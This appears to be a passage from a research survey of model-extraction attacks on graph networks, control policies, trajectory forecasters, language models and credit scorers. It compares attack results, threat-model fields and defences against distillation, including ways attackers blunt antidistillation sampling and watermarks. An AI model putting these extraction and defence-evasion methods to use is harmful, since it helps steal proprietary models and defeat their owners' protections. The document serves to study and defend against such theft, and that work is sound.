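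Shen and colleagues compared attackers who had the links of their query graph with attackers who had only the node features. The second group first linked similar nodes, then adjusted the links to make the nodes easier to classify. The table gives fidelity when the target returned probabilities and both target and copy were GraphSAGE networks, a standard inductive design.

| Dataset | Real links | Reconstructed links |
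|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 88.4% | 88.2% |
| Pubmed | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Citeseer | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Coauthor | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| ACM | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| Amazon | 91.6% | 93.1% |

Losing the links barely lowered the copy's scores here, whereas it lowered them by 3 to 9 points in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. This is probably because a transductive target's outputs depend on the owner's real links, which the attacker can't see, while an inductive target's outputs depend on whatever links the attacker submits. Even invented links therefore match the inductive target's outputs, but they still have to be sensible. In one test on Citeseer, the copy reached 41.1% accuracy with random links, 73.7% with links between similar nodes, and 87.9% with the adjusted links.

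These attackers had more help than the comparison suggests. Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the class of every query node, and used those classes to adjust the links and train the copy's final layers. The query graph contained 30% of each dataset, while the target was trained on 20%. The copies might therefore have been fairly accurate even without any answers from the target. The known classes also make it harder to interpret the results for a third kind of output, in which the service returns only each node's position on a two-dimensional plot. Copies of GraphSAGE targets still reached 71% to 94% fidelity, but the class labels must have come from the attacker's own data because the plot positions don't include them.

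### Recent results on graphs

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński et al., 2025) studies attackers who can query only a few nodes and receive only labels. Its attack on inductive models starts with a graph network whose weights are random and never trained. The network is still useful because averaging over neighbours places similar nodes close together. The attacker groups the nodes into one cluster per available query, queries the node nearest each cluster's centre, and trains only a small classifier on top of the network. The table shows accuracy after 100 queries to a GraphSAGE target.

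| Dataset | Target | Data-free attack | Method of Shen and colleagues | Random network and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 13.6% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| CS | 93.9% | 24.8% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| Physics | 96.0% | 55.5% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 24.9% | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 38.6% | 64.9% | 65.5% |

Podhajski and colleagues write that the best earlier method needs about 5,000 queries to match their result on Physics. Their table doesn't support this, since the method of Shen and colleagues came within 0.6 points with the same 100 queries. However, that method received embeddings from the target as well as labels. The data-free attack normally uses 100 graphs of 250 nodes each, so a study of graphs should count queried nodes rather than requests.

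The success of the untrained network shows that a graph attacker can get useful features from a node's links to its neighbours, whereas an image attacker with few queries needs a pre-trained network to get them. Large pre-trained graph models now exist. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) notes that earlier attacks dealt only with small networks, and *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) reports that attackers can also copy the large ones.

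Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks on ten graphs under the same conditions in *GraphIP-Bench*. The stronger attacks that use real data lost little when the experimenters withheld either the features or the links, but collapsed when they withheld both. Attacks designed to work without real data often did about as well. An attack that trained a separate model to guess the links took 90 minutes to 16 hours on the seven smaller graphs, while the simplest attack took one or two minutes.

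The benchmark paper concludes that models trained on graphs whose links mostly join nodes of different classes are systematically harder to steal. The evidence for this is thin. The best attacks that used real data reached 77% fidelity on one such graph, built from the words of an article on the Roman Empire, but at least 93% on the other, which covers product ratings.

The ratings result also differs from the pattern in image classifiers, where fidelity tends to stay near the target's accuracy. The ratings target was right only about 42% of the time, so a copy with 93% fidelity must repeat at least 88% of its mistakes, even if it also repeats every correct answer. A target that gave most products the same few ratings would be easy to copy, mistakes included, so the high fidelity needn't mean that the copy captured anything subtle.

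Knowledge of the links fits under the existing heading of training data, but it needs its own entry because an attacker can have good features without links, or links without good features. The capability entry should also record whether the attacker can submit a graph or can only query nodes in the owner's graph. *GraphIP-Bench* similarly says that a query budget alone doesn't specify what information a graph attacker can use.

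An attacker may also want the links themselves, for example to learn which users of a social network are friends. Success then depends on how many real links the attacker recovers. Fidelity is a poor measure of this, because in the experiments of Shen and colleagues the copy performed as well with reconstructed links as with real ones.

### Copying a control policy

In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. The action also helps determine the next state. In Cart-Pole, a standard test, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and receives a point for every step that the pole stays up.

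Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, assumed an attacker who can run the target in its normal environment and watch, for example by buying a robot and seeing how it reacts. The attacker sees each state and the action that follows, but no probabilities, and can't set the states. An image attacker can send any picture next. This attacker gets only the states that the target's own actions lead to. (The paper's formal proof is more generous and lets the attacker feed randomly selected states to the target.)

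Training a copy only on the recorded pairs of states and actions is risky because small errors accumulate. If the copy picks a different action 1% of the time, its probability of matching the target throughout a 200-step game is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. After a deviation, it may reach states that the target never visited, so the attacker has no examples for them.

Access to the environment helps with this problem, because the attacker can let the copy act and correct it. Chen and colleagues used a method called generative adversarial imitation learning:

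1. The copy plays in the environment and produces its own sequence of states and actions.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the copy's sequences from the target's.
3. The copy changes its behaviour to make the two harder to tell apart, and the process repeats.

The attacker also used the environment to find out which algorithm the owner had used to train the target. Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies with each of five common algorithms, recorded their actions, and trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of actions. On Cart-Pole, with 200 actions, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 54% to 99% depending on the algorithm. Knowing the algorithm was useful because copies trained with the wrong one rarely earned as much reward as the target.

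### Reward and behaviour

Chen and colleagues adapted both accuracy and fidelity. For accuracy, they compared the total reward that the target and the copy can expect over a game of $T$ steps. If $a_i^*$ is the target's action in state $s_i$ and $a_i$ the copy's, the attack succeeds when the gap is at most $\delta$:

$$\left| \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i^*)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big] \right| \leq \delta$$

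They measured fidelity as the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same states. Two policies can earn the same reward and still have low fidelity. For example, one policy might balance the pole by pushing left, right, left, and another by pushing right, left, right. Both could earn 200 points without ever choosing the same action at the same step.

The best copies earned the target's full reward on Cart-Pole. For PPO, one of the five algorithms, the distance between the copy's and the target's action probabilities was below 0.05 in 97% of states, where 0 means identical. A policy trained independently with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the target, so the similarity must have come from copying. The researchers measured this similarity by sampling 100 actions from each policy in the same state, which would be hard for an attacker who can't set the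 state. They tested imitation only on Cart-Pole, which has two actions, so the results may not extend to a robot with many joints.

A further experiment showed that the environment strongly limits what the attacker copies. Chen and colleagues trained targets to give a secret sequence of responses in artificial states that never occur in normal play. The copies matched these targets' reward in the normal game but did not reproduce the secret responses.

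Access to the environment has no counterpart in the image threat model. It belongs under capabilities, next to the query budget, and the entry should state whether the attacker can set the starting state, run a copy in the same environment and observe the reward. All three are easy in a simulator but slow and expensive on a real road or in a factory. The training algorithm belongs under knowledge, separate from architecture, because two algorithms can train the same network.

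### Forecasting the path of a vehicle

Oliynyk and colleagues use trajectory prediction as an example of how a domain other than images can restrict an attacker. A vehicle's track has to be physically possible, so an attacker can't alter it as freely as pixels. They leave the study of such limits to future work.

Suppose the model receives a car's position every half second. If $x_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, the acceleration is

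$$a_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

A car recorded at 0, 10 and 20 metres, at half-second intervals, is travelling at a steady 20 metres per second. Moving the last point forward by one metre implies a possible acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Moving it by three metres implies 12, which is more than an ordinary car can manage. Random queries are much less realistic. If an attacker draws each position independently from a 100-metre stretch of road, the car jumps back and forth at an average of 240 kilometres per hour.

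The same rules are public, so they can help the attacker. An attacker with no recorded tracks can calculate a plausible one from a chosen starting speed and a series of moderate accelerations. Like published averages for a table, the rules provide knowledge about valid inputs that the data-free level doesn't capture. This knowledge isn't enough to reproduce real traffic, because drivers also follow lanes and react to one another.

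Oliynyk and colleagues list the restriction on valid inputs under the attacker's data, although their remark is about altered inputs, which matter mainly for transferability. The restriction affects both the attacker's data and transferability, so the threat model should have a separate entry for which inputs are valid and whether the service checks this. Both queries and adversarial examples should respect the restriction. Tables need the same entry because values in different columns can contradict one another, but for images it would be empty.

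The goals of accuracy and fidelity are measured as they are for models that predict numbers, but in metres. Accuracy is the average distance between the forecast and the path the vehicle actually took, and fidelity is the average distance between the copy's forecast and the target's.

An average error in metres can still hide the errors that matter most. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a forecast 2 metres too far along the lane is a tenth of a second early, but the same error to the side can put the car in the next lane. Reporting the two directions separately would show whether a copy predicts lane changes when the target does.

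## Comparing attacks under the adapted threat model

A threat model also determines which attacks can fairly be compared. For image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues propose comparing two attacks only if they assume the same attacker knowledge. The attackers' goals and capabilities need not match in advance, because researchers can report accuracy, fidelity and the number of queries for any attack. Knowledge has to match because it shapes the method. For example, a data-free attack is no longer data-free if it receives real photographs. Both attacks must also be scored on the same test data.

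### The 24 combinations for image classifiers

Four levels of data, three levels of output and two architecture cases give

$$4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$$

combinations of knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted their 47 papers into these combinations. A paper that tested several settings appears in each of them. Knockoff Nets appears in four, because its experiments covered labels and probabilities, each with the same and with a different architecture. When a paper left out a detail, they placed it in every combination it might belong to.

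Six of the 24 combinations had no studies, a third had at most one paper, and more than half had at most three. The most studied combination, in which the attacker has non-problem-domain data, receives only labels and uses a different architecture, had at most 11 papers. The exact number is uncertain because two of those papers did not make the architecture clear. This combination therefore accounts for at most 55 of the 1,081 possible pairs among all 47 papers.

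At least five of the six gaps involve explanations. No paper tested an attacker who receives explanations and has either problem-domain or non-problem-domain data. Oliynyk and colleagues also found few attacks of any kind that use problem-domain data, although they consider this possibly the most practical case for images. Most researchers preferred attackers who know little, because a successful attack by one threatens more services. Attackers who know more are better for testing a defence against the worst case.

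Two papers in the same combination may still not be comparable, because the 24 combinations leave out pre-training, which seemed to help far more than a matching architecture in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

### The cost of a finer scale

The adapted threat model has more fields, so it produces many more combinations. Suppose a scale for language models has four levels of data and five kinds of output (text, top log-probabilities, complete logits, a reasoning summary or a full reasoning trace). It also records whether the attacker can start from the owner's base model, and whether the answers come from the attacker's own queries, from customers' requests or from bought transcripts. That gives

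$$4 \times 5 \times 2 \times 3 = 120$$

combinations. The choice of fields is only an illustration, and 120 is a low count. A service can return log-probabilities and reasoning together, so a stricter scale would combine three levels of scores with three levels of reasoning (none, summary, full). This raises the total to 216.

If each of 47 papers fell into one combination at random, about 45 of the 1,081 possible pairs would match on the 24-part scale and about 9 on the 120-part scale. Real papers cluster in popular settings, so more pairs would match, but at least 73 of the 120 combinations would be empty. If the scale is fine enough to guarantee a fair comparison, each attack may have no other attack to be compared with.

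One way to reduce the problem is to record every field but require a match only on those that affect the result being compared. In the experiments on BERT classifiers, for example, matching the architecture made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to transferability. The architecture field would therefore need to match when comparing attacks on transferability, but not on accuracy.

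Comparisons between attacks with unequal access can also be informative. An attacker who receives probabilities can always ignore everything except the most likely label. If a label-only attack reaches 90% fidelity and a probability-based attack reaches 85% against the same target with the same queries, the label-only attack is better, because it reached higher fidelity with less information. If the probability-based attack had scored higher, the extra information might explain the difference. This reasoning works only when one attacker receives all the information the other does, so it can't settle a comparison between an attacker with logits and one with reasoning traces.

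The most reliable way to compare attacks is for one team to run many of them under the same conditions. *Cutpurse* did this for tabular models and also corrected a reporting habit that no threat model would reveal. The earlier Autolycus paper trained several substitutes and reported the one that best matched the target on the test data, whereas *Cutpurse* reports the average.

### Six attacks on the same language model

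In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a comparison of this kind for language models. They cite the work on image classifiers and similarly criticize earlier studies for changing the models, data and query budget all at once. Their attacker sees only text and has no access to token probabilities, weights or private training data. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every substitute started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

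They compared six attacks:

- SeqKD sends prompts from a shared pool and trains the substitute on the answers.
- Model Leeching puts the prompts into templates and keeps only the final answer from each response.
- QEDKS writes most of its own prompts, using templates and follow-up questions.
- SODA starts from the SeqKD copy and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
- LoRD also contrasts the target's answers with the substitute's, over repeated rounds.
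- GAD trains a second network to tell the two models' answers apart, and trains the substitute to fool it.

Each attack had 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two answers. They scaled it so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Repetition is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one.

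| Attack | Accuracy | Similarity to target | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The copies produced by SeqKD and Model Leeching were equally accurate, but the SeqKD copy's answers resembled the target's far more. Model Leeching discards the target's explanations and phrasing, so its copy can learn to give the right answer in a very different form. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

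The attacks also rank differently depending on the task, which the average doesn't show. Of the attacks compared, Model Leeching had the highest score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, at 63.4%, but the lowest on arithmetic word problems, at 77.5%. GAD had the highest arithmetic score, 86.1%, and the lowest MMLU score, 35.1%.

The attackers' knowledge was not quite equal. About 80% of SeqKD's prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and most of the others came from public datasets that include the training questions for five of the six accuracy tests. QEDKS started with three prompts and generated the other 997. Under the image rule, SeqKD and QEDKS would belong to different data levels. The attacks also used different training settings. For example, Model Leeching and QEDKS used ten times SeqKD's learning rate and went through the data twice instead of once. The table therefore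 compares whole attacks and can't isolate the effect of any one part.

Small differences in the table mean little. The choice of test questions alone gives each average a sampling error of about half a point. In a later experiment, SeqKD scored 58.29% and 0.374 in what appears to be the same setting. Its accuracy there was 2.8 points lower than in the table, which is more than the gap between the best and fourth-best attacks.

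### Why larger budgets did not always help

More queries almost always produced a better copy of an image classifier, but Liu and colleagues found no such pattern when they repeated four of their attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. Each cell gives accuracy, then similarity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
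| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack collects and uses answers. This explanation fits Model Leeching well, because every additional bare answer moves the copy further from the target's style. It fits SeqKD less well, because SeqKD trains on complete answers. With 10,000 queries, 46% of the four-word sequences in the SeqKD copy's answers were repeats, so the copy had probably begun to loop. They did not adjust the training settings to the number of queries, which may explain part of the decline.

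Another possible explanation is that the copies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same developer as the target and already follows instructions well. Training it on a few thousand ordinary answers could improve it only a little and could easily make it worse. In the first column, with 100 queries, all four copies had almost the same scores, although the attacks differ considerably. SeqKD could have adjusted its substitute's weights only three or four times by then, so these scores are probably close to those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any theft.

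Liu and colleagues report no scores for the untrained substitute or for the target, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between them each attack closed. The experiment compares the finished copies but doesn't show that any attack copied much from the target. Future comparisons should include both scores, as Gudibande and colleagues did for their copies of ChatGPT.

### Why defences worked against some attacks and not others

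Liu and colleagues tested ten defences, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and the untuned Qwen2.5-7B as the starting substitute. Three of the defences alter the target's answers to make them poor training material. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) favours words that are likely to harm a copy, DOGe retrains the target's last layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before the customer sees it. The table shows how much each defence changed the copy's accuracy, in percentage points.

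| Attack | Accuracy without defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

Only ADS against QEDKS had a sizeable effect. Liu and colleagues explain that each attack uses the answers differently, so an alteration that ruins one kind of training may barely affect another. It may matter just as much that only the QEDKS copy had gained much from the attack, which left the defence little to undo in the others. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, the SeqKD and SODA copies agreed with the target about 25% of the time, while the untouched Qwen2.5-7B agreed 28% of the time.

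Three other defences look for suspicious queries. Two flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions look unlike normal traffic, but at most 5% of SeqKD batches. An attacker with realistic user prompts is therefore harder to detect, and also gets better training material. The third, PRADA, detected almost nothing from either attack.

The remaining four defences try to prove a theft afterwards. Three hide a statistical mark in the answers and look for it in the suspected copy. The marks often failed to carry over, and one test gave a false alarm, with a p-value of about 0.00000003 for a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers. A p-value that low would normally count as near-certain evidence of the mark. The fourth defence, DuFFin, compares how the target and a suspect answer a set of test questions. It ranked two of the three stolen copies below all four innocent models,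 and the third below two of them. However, three of the innocent models were Qwen models, so they would be expected to answer similarly to a Qwen target.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) held the attack fixed and varied the defence. The attacker sent 10,000 prompts to Qwen3-14B, one query each, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the answers. Of nine defence settings, only removing the written reasoning clearly reduced the copy's performance. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, but its programming score did not fall. Paraphrasing the answers had almost no effect, and replacing up to 30% of them with wrong ones mainly hurt general conversation.

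How effective a defence appears can also depend on the assumed attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tested ADS under three sets of assumptions about how many queries attackers can make, how many distinct prompts they have, and which settings the service lets them control. In the original evaluation, the attacker asked each of 5,231 arithmetic problems once, and ADS reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the target's by about 20%. Libon and colleagues found that much of this protection disappeared when the attacker deleted repeated passages before training. With twice as many queries as problems, the attacker could ask again whenever an answer was wrong, and the weaker versions of ADS lost nearly all their effect. Letting the attacker choose the first word of the answer added about five points to the copy's accuracy.

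To check for wrong answers, the attacker must know the right ones, which is a separate kind of knowledge that the four data levels don't record. Further training after the theft also matters. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that weakened a copy at first made little difference once its owner had trained it further.

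The rankings may not hold for an attack on a current commercial model. Javaheri and colleagues also copied commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other experiments used open models much smaller and weaker than the leading commercial services of late 2026. The main models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark date from 2024 and do not produce the long reasoning traces that distillers now seek. The same developer made both the target and the substitute in each pair, which a real attacker usually can't arrange.

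### A profile for a language model service

The table compares the completed profiles of SeqKD in the benchmark and the MiniMax campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026. "Unchanged" means the field works as it does for images. "Redefined" means the field exists for images but needs different values, and "new" means the image threat model has no such field.

| Field | Status | SeqKD in the benchmark | MiniMax campaign |
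|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Redefined | Mostly real users' prompts | Prompts for coding and tool use |
| Distinct prompts | New | 1,000 | Not disclosed |
| Correct answers known | New | None used | Not disclosed |
| Outputs | Redefined | Text only | Text and tool use; access to reasoning not disclosed |
| Settings the attacker controls | New | None beyond the prompt | Those of the commercial service |
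| Knowledge of the base model | Redefined | Same family, different weights | Base model not public |
| Pre-trained models available | Redefined | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MiniMax's own models |
| Number of queries | Unchanged | 1,000 | Over 13 million |
| Output tokens | New | At most 1.5 million | Not disclosed |
| Source of answers | New | Direct queries to one fixed model | Fraudulent accounts; the target changed during the campaign |
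| Training after the theft | New | None | Not disclosed |
| Goal and measure | Redefined | General ability and similarity | Coding and tool use; no measurements published |

MiniMax had at least 13,000 times as many exchanges as the benchmark attacker and wanted a narrower set of skills. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well MiniMax's copying worked, even though both attackers trained a model on another model's text. The blanks in the last column also limit comparisons between real campaigns. Providers could fill in several of them, such as the number of tokens and distinct prompts, without revealing how they detect attackers.

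Another campaign would need different entries. According to ClawBeat, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The goal entry would therefore change, and reasoning would become the most important output to access. For a company that buys other people's conversations, the most important entry would be where the answers come from. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

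### A profile for a credit-scoring model

The second profile is hypothetical. A lender offers loan brokers an online service that returns a decision, a probability of repayment rounded to a whole percentage and, after a refusal, a change that would have led to approval. Khouna and colleagues mention credit as a natural use for such counterfactual explanations because they show refused applicants how to improve their chances. The attacker is a broker who wants to predict the lender's decisions without paying for each one.

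| Field | Status | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Redefined | No rows from the lender; national statistics on income and debt, and a public table of another bank's customers |
| Columns, units and permitted values | New | Known from the application form, except for data the lender buys from a credit bureau |
| Valid inputs | New | The service rejects contradictory applications, such as 30 years of work at age 19 |
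| Outputs | Redefined | Decision, rounded probability, and one counterfactual after a refusal; the broker can't choose the region searched |
| Model family | Redefined | Unknown, but the probabilities may reveal it |
| Preprocessing | New | Unknown |
| Pre-trained models available | Redefined | Public tabular models such as TabPFN |
| Number of queries | Unchanged | 1,000 |
| Source of answers | New | One broker account; the broker chooses each application |
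| Goal and measure | Unchanged | Fidelity, reported separately for approvals and refusals |

Fidelity also suits this attacker because it is easier to measure than accuracy. The broker can set aside some of the lender's answers and immediately compare the copy's answers with them. Measuring accuracy would require knowing which applicants repaid. That can take years, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

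The separate scores are necessary because a copy that approves everyone would otherwise look faithful to a lender that approves most applicants.

None of the main tabular attacks fits this profile completely. TEMPEST also relied on statistics, but in its main tests they described the population the target had learned from. TabKD assumes that the scale of every column is known. The attacker in *Cutpurse* has rows from the same dataset, sees unrounded probabilities and uses the target's model family. This broker is worse off on all three points, so it would probably achieve lower fidelity than *Cutpurse* reports. But the *Cutpurse* attack does not use explanations, while the broker gets a counterfactual with every refusal, which marks a point close to the lender's decision boundary. Since each attacker has something the other lacks, establishing which is in the stronger position would require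 running both attacks on the same credit model, once with the counterfactuals and once without.
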